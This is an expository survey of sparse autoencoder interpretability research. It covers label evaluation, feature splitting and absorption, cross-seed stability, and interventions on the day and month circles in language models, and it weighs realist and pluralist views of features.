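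Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built these activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

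In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that labels scored about as well for autoencoders fitted to a language model with random weights as for those fitted to a trained one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, infers that such scores do not necessarily distinguish what a network has learned from structure that is present without training. One likely source is the text. Two texts that share many words give even a random network similar inputs, so some latents will be active on both.

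A realist about features therefore cannot treat readable labels as strong evidence that an autoencoder has found the true set of features. The scores do not show that it has missed the true set either, since a correct latent would also score highly. The labels can still be accurate, because a description can correctly predict when a latent is active even if the latent's direction is random.

### Coffee and coffins

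It is much easier to test whether a label correctly describes a latent's activity, and one well-chosen word can be enough. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 labeled "references to coffee". It was active on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the latent and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent evidently represents, at least in part, a string of letters, which texts about coffee would not have revealed.

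Other labels failed in different ways. A latent with a label about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on the exposure of a photograph. A third, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It was active after phrases such as "cup of", including in "cup of poison".

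These cases do not show how often labels are wrong, because the researchers chose them to illustrate problems and did not take a representative sample. The researchers also found labels that passed their tests. A different coffee latent, in layer 18, was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. A latent for hypothetical statements was most active on "have" after "would", as expected from its label.

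Even a sensible label may not distinguish a latent from its neighbours. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee-related labels, so the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. One list, for a latent about cafés and coffee culture, included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar". After they adjusted for differences in scale, the intended latent responded most strongly to its own list in only two of the five cases.

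In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that labels written by human experts also often fail to distinguish one latent from another. The experts used only 235 different labels for 722 latents from two language models, and they gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 of them. A label provides 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a latent, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven latents.

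The usual score is the same for two latents that have the same label and are active on the same test texts, even if they behave differently on other texts. McCann argues that this scoring therefore rewards general descriptions over specific ones.

Several latents can correctly share a label, however, because a network may represent the same content more than once, especially in different layers. McCann's better evidence is that the experts noted that some "plural nouns" latents were active in algebra and others in scientific writing. In those cases the experts saw a narrower category than the one they wrote down.

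### Tests with near misses and weak activations

A label can be too broad as well as too narrow, and tests on random texts often miss this. Suppose a second latent, in the same collection of 10,000 texts, is active only on the 100 in French, but its label is "not in English". A tester draws 50 of the French texts and 50 random texts on which the latent is inactive. Only about 9% of the inactive texts are in a foreign language, so the label is wrong about four or five of the 100 test texts and scores about 0.95. If the tester replaces the 50 random texts with 50 in Spanish or Italian, the label is wrong about all 50 and the score falls to 0.5. The correct label, "French", scores 1 on both tests.

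*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already warned that broad descriptions, which have good recall but poor precision, can create an illusion of interpretability. It said that the 2023 score from Bills and colleagues depended too heavily on recall, and that measuring precision with a large model took a lot of compute. The researchers instead used short word patterns with gaps, which take less compute because they can be checked without a language model. Such patterns could describe "coff" well but would be poor at describing a topic such as regret.

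Several newer methods change the texts instead. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides a latent's activations into bands, from inactive to strongest, and shows texts from every band to the model that writes the label. A model then uses the label to predict each test text's band. This test would count against the label "French" for the first imaginary latent, because the label gives no reason to place Spanish texts above Japanese ones or Japanese above English.

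*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses weak activations, giving the labelling model up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. Its tests include near misses, which are texts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Two different language models write labels and test each other's, which makes it less likely that a label succeeds only because the same tendencies shaped both the label and the test.

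McCann proposes comparing a latent with its closest rivals. A judge receives one text on which only the first latent is active and another on which only the rival is active, and picks the one that fits the first latent's label. If both latents are active on plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" will do no better than chance. McCann credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with a related method, which penalises labels that are too broad by using inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

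*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a latent is active on the texts where it should be, without using a label. One reason for a missed activation is absorption, in which a latent for "math" stays inactive because a more specific one for "algebra" activates instead.

These methods help expose wrong labels, as the Spanish and Italian example shows. It is less clear how much they improve researchers' final labels. A score of 0.8 on near misses can't be compared with 0.9 on random texts, so researchers can only show an improvement by scoring old and new labels on the same test. McCann has not yet tried the proposed score with a judge. It would also be useful to repeat Korznikov and colleagues' comparison using near misses, since their inactive texts were random. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 might then grow or disappear.

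Choosing near misses means guessing which other labels might be right. For the coffee latent, texts about tea and cocoa are near misses in topic, and they would have supported the label "references to coffee". "Coffin" is a near miss only in spelling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes a similar distinction. A latent that supposedly tracks a point of grammar should respond the same way when the tester changes the words, but a latent for a particular word need not.

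## Do different decompositions of one network agree?

A label describes one latent in one autoencoder, and another autoencoder trained on the same layer may have no latent like it. If a network has a single list of features, different autoencoders should recover that list, or at least parts of it. Researchers have tested this by keeping the network fixed and varying properties of the autoencoder, such as its number of latents and its random initial weights.

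### Larger dictionaries

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several latents with narrow categories often replace one latent with a broad category, which is called *feature splitting*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

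Splitting alone does not contradict realism, because a network could have a feature for base64 in general and others for its parts, and a small dictionary might have room only for the general one. Leask and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for the true list of features, which they call *canonical*. The list must be unique and complete, and its features must be atomic, meaning that they do not break down into smaller parts.

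"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether small dictionaries leave things out by adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. The dictionaries come from eight sparse autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. If adding a latent reduces the error in the rebuilt activations, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacks. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the rebuilt activation now contains it twice.

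Whether adding a latent from the larger dictionary reduced the smaller dictionary's error depended largely on the cosine between that latent's direction and the most similar direction in the smaller dictionary. Latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. In the larger dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents were below this threshold, and adding all of them to the dictionary of 768 reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on "make sure" and had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some features, in addition to representing others coarsely.

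The other latents in the larger dictionary resembled latents in the smaller one and could replace them. However, some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents combine the ones they resemble. Suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents and needs two active to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine and needs only one active. The nine latents contain no new information, but the training objective favours them because fewer are active at a time.

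To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-autoencoder* on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries instead of on a network's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down the dictionary's latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words with a capital E.

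The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% in a layer of this size. A latent's parts were also meaningful enough that GPT-4o-mini, given their labels, picked the latent's own label out of five options 73% of the time.

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. Their meta-autoencoder leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, however, so a latent for Einstein might carry something that "German", "famous" and "scientist" together do not. A realist can accept the conclusion and argue that the sparsity penalty led the dictionary to combine true features into compounds. The meta-autoencoder's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, but this is only weak evidence that both found the real parts, because both ultimately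 derive from the activations of the same layer.

A pluralist would say that "Einstein" and "German scientist" are both good categories, and that the choice between them depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, but they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The training objective does not reveal the right dictionary size either. Suppose a layer has two units and its activations all have length one. Half of them point within 30 degrees of the first unit's axis and half within 30 degrees of the second's, so they form two clusters. If an autoencoder can use only one latent at a time and has one along each axis, its average error is 8.7% of the activation's squared length. If it instead has 1,000 latents in random directions, not fitted to the data, the nearest is on average less than a fifth of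 a degree away, and the error falls to about 0.002%. A realist who thinks the right answer is two needs another reason to prefer it, such as a penalty on dictionary size.

### Absorption

Sparsity can also make a latent for a general category miss some of the category's members. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows why such a latent may stay inactive when a latent for a more specific feature is active. In the paper's example, the general feature, or parent, is "begins with S", and the specific feature, or child, is "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent.

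Let **p** and **c** be perpendicular unit vectors in the directions of the parent and child features. Let *p*₁₁ be the share of inputs with both features and *p*₁₀ the share with the parent alone. If each feature has its own latent, both latents equal 1 on "short", and only the parent's latent equals 1 on other words that begin with S. The average sum of the latents' values is then 2*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀. Training reduces this sum through the sparsity penalty.

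Now move a fraction δ of the parent's contribution into the child's latent. The child's latent gets the direction **c** + δ**p**, and the value of the parent's latent on "short" falls to 1 − δ. The rebuilt activation for "short" is

$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{p}+(\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{p})=\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c},$$

which is correct whatever δ is. But the average sum of the values is now

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

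This is lowest when δ is 1, where it equals *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀, so training favours a solution in which the parent's latent is completely inactive on "short".

The derivation allows the child's direction to become longer than one, which most designers of autoencoders forbid. At δ = 1, its length is about 1.41. If we shrink it back to one, the latent's value has to rise to 1.41, and the sum becomes 1.41*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀. Absorption still lowers the sum, but by less. For example, if the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the sum is 0.30 without absorption and 0.27 with it.

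Chanin and colleagues used those frequencies in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent was active only when the child was absent, and the child's latent pointed along a mixture of the parent and child directions. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. A milder form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so absorption does not require strictly nested categories.

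The same pattern appeared in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to be active on words that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. A different latent, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

To find where the information about the first letter had gone, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations along one direction. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its value on "short" was about five times the main latent's usual value, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction as the main latent usually does.

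The researchers then prompted the model to give the first letter of "short", set one latent at a time to zero, and measured how strongly the model still favoured S over the average wrong letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test with the probe's direction taken out of that latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The latent's effect on spelling therefore came from the probe direction it had absorbed.

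Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Splitting causes less trouble for anyone labelling latents. In another autoencoder, the category "begins with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase, and both were easy to recognise.

The label "begins with S, except for *short*" predicts when the first latent is active better than "begins with S" does. But the latent belongs to the autoencoder, and the exception comes from the sparsity penalty, not from the language model. The model's own activation on "short" still had a component along the "begins with S" direction, and the model used it to give the right letter.

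This result favours realism about at least one category, because it gives a reason to say that the autoencoder got the boundary wrong. But that reason depends on evidence from outside the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues chose to look for first letters before they trained the probe, and they tested the model on a spelling task. A pluralist could reply that they showed which category matters for spelling, and that a task about the meaning of "short" might require a different one.

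### Categories that return

Realists have a reply to both splitting and absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a dictionary can lose a true feature as it grows and recover it when it grows further. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of atoms, their term for directions from a fixed set.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the atoms are arranged and combined, no exact description can use fewer directions per input than the atoms do. A description with a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. This gives realists the extra criterion they needed in the two-cluster example, since the theorem covers both dictionary size and the number of active latents.

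The theorem also shows when a compound such as "blue square" can replace its parts. It requires the strengths of features that occur together to vary freely. A single direction for "blue square" can replace separate latents for blue and square only if the strengths of blue and square are always in the same ratio. If some squares are bright blue and others barely blue, one direction cannot describe them all exactly.

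In practice, dictionaries are too small to hold all the atoms and never rebuild the activations exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary, if good enough, still recovers the most common atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more. They therefore predict that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one instead of splitting into finer categories. This prediction does not follow from an ordinary account of splitting.

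They tested it on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in each of the five larger dictionaries.

The theory also predicts that a general category will reappear once a dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its subcategories. The table shows how one such category, "begins with A", first split. Each figure is the share of inputs starting with the given letters that activated the latent.

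| First letters | Latent for A, 512 latents | Main latent for A, 2,048 latents |
|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% |
| ap | 88% | 34% |
| as | 99% | 39% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, a separate latent was active on 87% of the inputs that began with "ab", which is what Chanin and colleagues would expect. But at still larger sizes, the best latent for A became more accurate again, as the theory predicts.

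The temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. But Chanin and colleagues found that in less sparse dictionaries, which allow more active latents, the latents missed fewer words with a given first letter but were also active on more words without it.

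Larger dictionaries sometimes separated categories that smaller ones had merged. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary was active on both mathematical transforms and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. In the largest dictionary, the two topics had separate latents. A realist can therefore treat some polysemantic latents as a sign that the dictionary is too small.

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that every size of dictionary gives a different but equally good division. The common latents persisted, though they might not have. Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different collections of text and found counterparts for 26% to 59% of the directions, so shared training text cannot explain all of the agreement. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was at most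 15%.

The evidence is weaker for the less common latents, and embedding models may differ from the models that write text. Even a complete list of the network's categories might not settle which one a particular neuron represents. The largest dictionary contained chains such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", and Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 pairs in which one latent's category appeared to lie inside another's. A complete list might therefore include both "face" and "whole face", which would show that the network has both categories but not which of them the neuron represents.

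### The same data with different random weights

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers that depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

Two dictionaries may contain the same latents in a different order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that matches each latent with a different partner in the other dictionary to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

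Dictionaries with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. By contrast, Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents had a counterpart when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size.

A third result lies in between. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent in one of them reappeared in the others about 75% of the time on average. The table compares the four results. In the "Design" column, "penalty" means the standard sparsity penalty and "largest *k*" means the version without it.

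| Model | Latents | Design | Latents with a counterpart in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Several sizes | Penalty | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Largest *k* | 75% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Largest *k* | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Largest *k* | 30% |

The autoencoder's design explains part of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs on the same GPT-2 layer, with the same number of latents and about the same number active at once. In autoencoders trained with the penalty, 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, compared with 52% in autoencoders that kept only the largest 64 values. The autoencoders with the penalty explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

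Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of latents in common fell as they enlarged the dictionaries. They attribute the earlier figures above 90% partly to smaller dictionaries and partly to the design. The effect of the language model is harder to isolate because the dictionary for Llama was also the largest.

The matching rule probably explains much less. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a counterpart, which is more lenient. But Paulo and Belrose got almost the same figure when they let latents share counterparts, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues.

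The threshold is also a category boundary that researchers have to draw. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. That is not very close, but it is far too close to be a coincidence, because the nearest of 16,384 random directions in a layer of GPT-2's size would have a cosine of only about 0.14. A stricter threshold lowers the share of stable latents in every design. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, because latents in Gemma became redundant at a lower similarity.

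Some latents without a counterpart are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose describe one whose label was about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The label scored 0.865 in a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and a label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other autoencoder would have had no reason to think the model distinguished such citations.

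### Is the disagreement a failure of search?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses, which is close to the pluralist view. But they also attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. A realist can take this as a sign that the search is poor and that different dictionaries capture different parts of the same set of features.

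If that were the whole explanation, the runs should together gradually complete the list, leaving few latents unique to one run. Paulo and Belrose checked this with nine seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

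Longer training does not remove the disagreement either. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then settled at about 8%.

The latents that do reappear are better evidence for the realist. In the main experiment with GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. The unstable latents mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the labels of stable latents. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The runs therefore agree best on the latents that contribute most to reconstruction and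 prediction. This agreement is also predicted by Peng and colleagues' theory, under which dictionaries recover common features first.

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, although many still had labels that scored well. Unlike label scores, which are similar for trained and random networks, the stability of a latent depends on structure that the language model learned in training.

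Agreement between runs still does not prove that a latent corresponds to a true feature. Chen and colleagues report that their method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active, produces consistent latents. But runs that share a method can share its errors, as with the French texts about dogs. For example, the penalty design gives very stable latents, but the derivation of absorption uses that same design. Every run could produce a latent for "begins with S, except for *short*".

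### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Even when two runs produce different individual latents, those latents may lie in the same *subspace*, a flat part of the activation space, such as a plane inside a three-dimensional space. Different pairs of arrows can describe the same plane, so comparing the arrows one by one would make matching descriptions look different.

Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 features in a 32-dimensional space to show how this could happen. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Across different seeds, the autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and did not match the true features well.

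The reason is that a point in a plane has only two coordinates. If several of the 20 features are present, many combinations of them produce the same point, and the autoencoder has little basis for selecting one. However, the runs did recover similar low-dimensional regions.

A realist can point out that the researchers put the 20 features there, so failing to find the same latents twice does not show that the features were absent. The researchers also recovered some of the features by a different method, grouping the examples in which only one unstable latent was active. A pluralist can answer that in a real network nobody knows whether the plane contains 20 features, 12, or none. If several descriptions fit the plane equally well, believing in one of them requires further evidence.

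In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents had an effective dimensionality of 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one run also described those of the other runs well.

This supports the explanation, but a subspace that takes up about 60% of a layer fills a much larger share of its space than a plane does in 32 dimensions. It would contain a good part of almost any set of directions, so two runs are more likely to agree on it by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains all unstable latents. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar but more general prediction, that the seed and the form of the sparsity penalty will affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on the subspaces that contain them.

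If the explanation is right, the vehicle in these cases is a subspace rather than a direction. An unstable latent is then just one direction that the autoencoder imposed on that subspace. The realist can still claim that the network has a definite structure, but not that each latent stands for one feature.

### Latents that divide a continuum

Some properties have no natural divisions. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so we should expect different runs to divide it differently. Paulo and Belrose mention the related possibility that a network represents some features along curves, such as the circles other researchers have found for days and months, and that each run approximates the curve with a different set of straight directions.

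Suppose, for example, that a network represents the years from 1900 to 2000 as points along a quarter of a circle, so that each year is 0.9 degrees from the next. One dictionary has directions at 1910, 1920, 1930 and so on, and another has them at 1915, 1925 and 1935. Any year within a dictionary's range is exactly a weighted sum of the two directions nearest to it. The latent at 1920 would be active from 1911 to 1929, and the latent at 1925 from 1916 to 1934.

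Both dictionaries describe the years perfectly, and within each dictionary the ranges overlap. A researcher using the first dictionary might label a latent "the 1910s and 1920s", and one using the second might label a latent "the years around 1925". Each label would accurately predict when its latent is active, but neither would show that the network itself has a period boundary at 1911 or 1934.

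Two latents can point in almost the same direction but have noticeably different categories. The directions for 1920 and 1925 are only 4.5 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.997), so the usual test of agreement would easily count the two latents as the same. Yet they share only 14 of the 24 years on which at least one of them is active.

Comparing when latents are active can reveal such differences. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a way to match latents across seeds by how closely their activations go together. Peng and colleagues compared their 4,096-latent dictionaries with larger ones by both direction and activation. By direction, 73% of the latents in one model and 69% in the other persisted in all the larger dictionaries. By activation, the figures fell to 60% and 66%.

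In the case of calendar years, the realist can say that the true feature is the year itself, a quantity the network represents along a curve, and that the ranges of years are a by-product of describing a curve with separate directions. This is a good answer because both dictionaries describe the same curve. A pluralist can accept it and add that historians who want a latent for the 1920s may choose whichever dictionary has one.

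Neither answer implies that the network has a boundary at 1920. It might have one if later layers processed the years on either side differently, for example because the model had learned when American women gained the right to vote. To find such a boundary, researchers would have to move an activation along the curve and see where the model's answers change.

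## Do interventions single out one description?

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal activation, made to see its effect on the output. One example is moving an activation along the curve for years to see where the model's answers change. On the use view, what a unit represents is determined by how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers have to find out how later layers use the unit, which they can't learn by recording its responses to photographs. On the realist view, the network has a true set of features and each one should affect behaviour, so changing a feature's vehicle should have the effect researchers would predict from that feature. Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than labels on both views.

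### Removing, swapping and steering

In the two-unit layer described earlier, "is written in French" lies along (0.71, 0.71) and "mentions a dog" lies along (−0.71, 0.71). A French text that mentions a dog has the activation (0, 1.41), which gives a reading of 1 along each direction.

*Removal*, or ablation, sets a reading to zero or to its average over many inputs. Removing the French reading leaves (−0.71, 0.71), the activation of an English text about a dog. If later layers use the French direction to choose the language of the next word, the model should now continue in English. If it doesn't, later layers may still use the direction, because the network may also carry the same information elsewhere.

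*Swapping*, or activation patching, copies a reading from a run on another input. If *h* is the original activation, *h*′ the activation on the other input and *v* a direction of length one, the edited activation is

$$h + (h'\cdot v - h\cdot v)\,v .$$

Copying the dog reading from a French text about cats should change the topic but not the language. Researchers can also swap a plane or a whole layer.

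*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, regardless of the original reading. Adding five times the French direction gives (3.54, 4.95), which has a French reading of 6, although no text in the example has a reading above 1. Steering can show that a direction can change the output, but the effect at a reading of 6 may not show what the network does at a reading of 1.

### Six levels of claim

Researchers can use a unit's activity to predict whether a photograph shows a face even if the network never uses that unit. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature by the evidence each requires. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

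| Level | What the claim requires | Example for a face feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation | The activation improves guesses about whether there is a face |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A linear decoder recovers it with little error |
| 3. Identification | The activations determine the feature's direction, up to order, sign and scale | Different methods have to arrive at the same "face" direction |
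| 4. Functional substitution | Behaviour stays the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | The network still recognises faces from rebuilt activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing "face" stops the network from looking for eyes |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of edits it was not fitted to | It predicts what happens when two faces exchange readings |

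Shi and colleagues do not present each level as requiring the previous one. For example, a feature can be accessible even when its direction is not identifiable, and a rebuilt activation can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation. Label scores usually support claims near the top of the table. Removing the latent for "short" affects the model's spelling, which is evidence for level 5.

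### Circles of days and months

Some of the best-known interventions concern the circles in which language models arrange days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven intervals, and did the same for months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 day problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 29 day problems and 143 month problems.

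To test whether the models used the circles, they trained a probe to find a plane in which the activations for the days formed a circle. They then replaced a prompt's position on the circle with the position of each of the other six days. They set the rest of the activation at the edited token to its average over all the prompts, to remove any other trace of the original day that could help the model. This took 294 runs for the days and 1,584 for the months. In early layers, the edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer with the activation from a prompt about the other day or month.

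The measure was the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one. With the probe's plane in layer 8 of Mistral, it averaged −2.58 for days, which corresponds to making the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. A plane that Engels and colleagues had found by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder gave −2.01, or about seven times. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the probe's plane gave 0.03, which is almost no preference. This favours the realist, since an autoencoder trained without any day problems found a plane that the model uses to solve them. But GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, and it solved only 8 and 10 problems, about as many as it would by guessing. A network can therefore contain these circles without being able to use them for this task.

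A circle can also arise from separate features for individual months. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The autoencoder only had to compress each list into far fewer dimensions and rebuild it. Each month was therefore a one-dimensional feature, present or absent, and nothing in the task required the autoencoder to encode where a month falls in the year.

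The twelve month directions nevertheless formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and an autoencoder with limited space can save space by giving similar directions to words that occur together. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the twelve features, so each month could still be decoded separately.

The swaps by Engels and colleagues do not rule out a similar origin for the circles in language models. Suppose seven separate day features have directions spaced evenly around a circle. When only day *k* is present, at strength 1, the activation is at

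$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

exactly where a single circular feature would put it. Replacing Monday with Thursday changes one angle on the first description, and turns one feature off and another on in the second. Both descriptions predict that the model will answer as though the prompt had said Thursday. Because each prompt names only one starting day, the plane is enough to identify it on either description.

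Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches how often they occur together. They contrast the months with a network trained to give the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not have produced the map they found in the network's activations. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the activation directions for the two coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. That network's computation clearly uses the coordinates themselves. For months in a language model, both explanations could be partly true, since months co-occur in a calendar pattern and the model also has to solve calendar problems.

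### Between Monday and Tuesday

Edits that fall between two days can test whether the model represents a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved the activation for a day towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

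They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). An edit of the same size along a direction for time of day, outside the circle, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. If the model used the angle to determine the time of day, the first edit should also have noticeably changed the predicted hour.

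When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Prompts that expressed uncertainty about two days produced activations that moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to one day's angle, rather than falling halfway between the two. These results favour seven states over a continuous ring. They also show that moving an activation in small steps can reveal a boundary inside a network.

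The evidence has limits. Part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the names of days, which are separate words, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those scores. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days are an unusually discrete concept, so a circle for colour might behave differently. And seven states arranged in a plane could still be one two-dimensional feature, because the definition Engels and colleagues use does not require continuity.

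### February or 14?

Swapping an activation into another context can distinguish between two labels for it if the labels predict different outputs there. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* with the question of which month comes six months after August. Near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the question, a group of directions determines the answer. These directions might encode "February", which is the obvious label, or "14", if the model added 6 to 8 because August is the eighth month.

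In the month question, the labels "February" and "14" predict the same answer, because February is the second month and 14 is 2 more than 12. The researchers therefore copied this part of the activation into an ordinary sum, where the labels predict different answers. "February" predicts that the model will answer with the month, or perhaps with 2, while "14" predicts that it will answer 14. In more than 60% of such swaps, the model gave the number that the addition account predicted, or that number plus 100. The swaps never made a month more likely.

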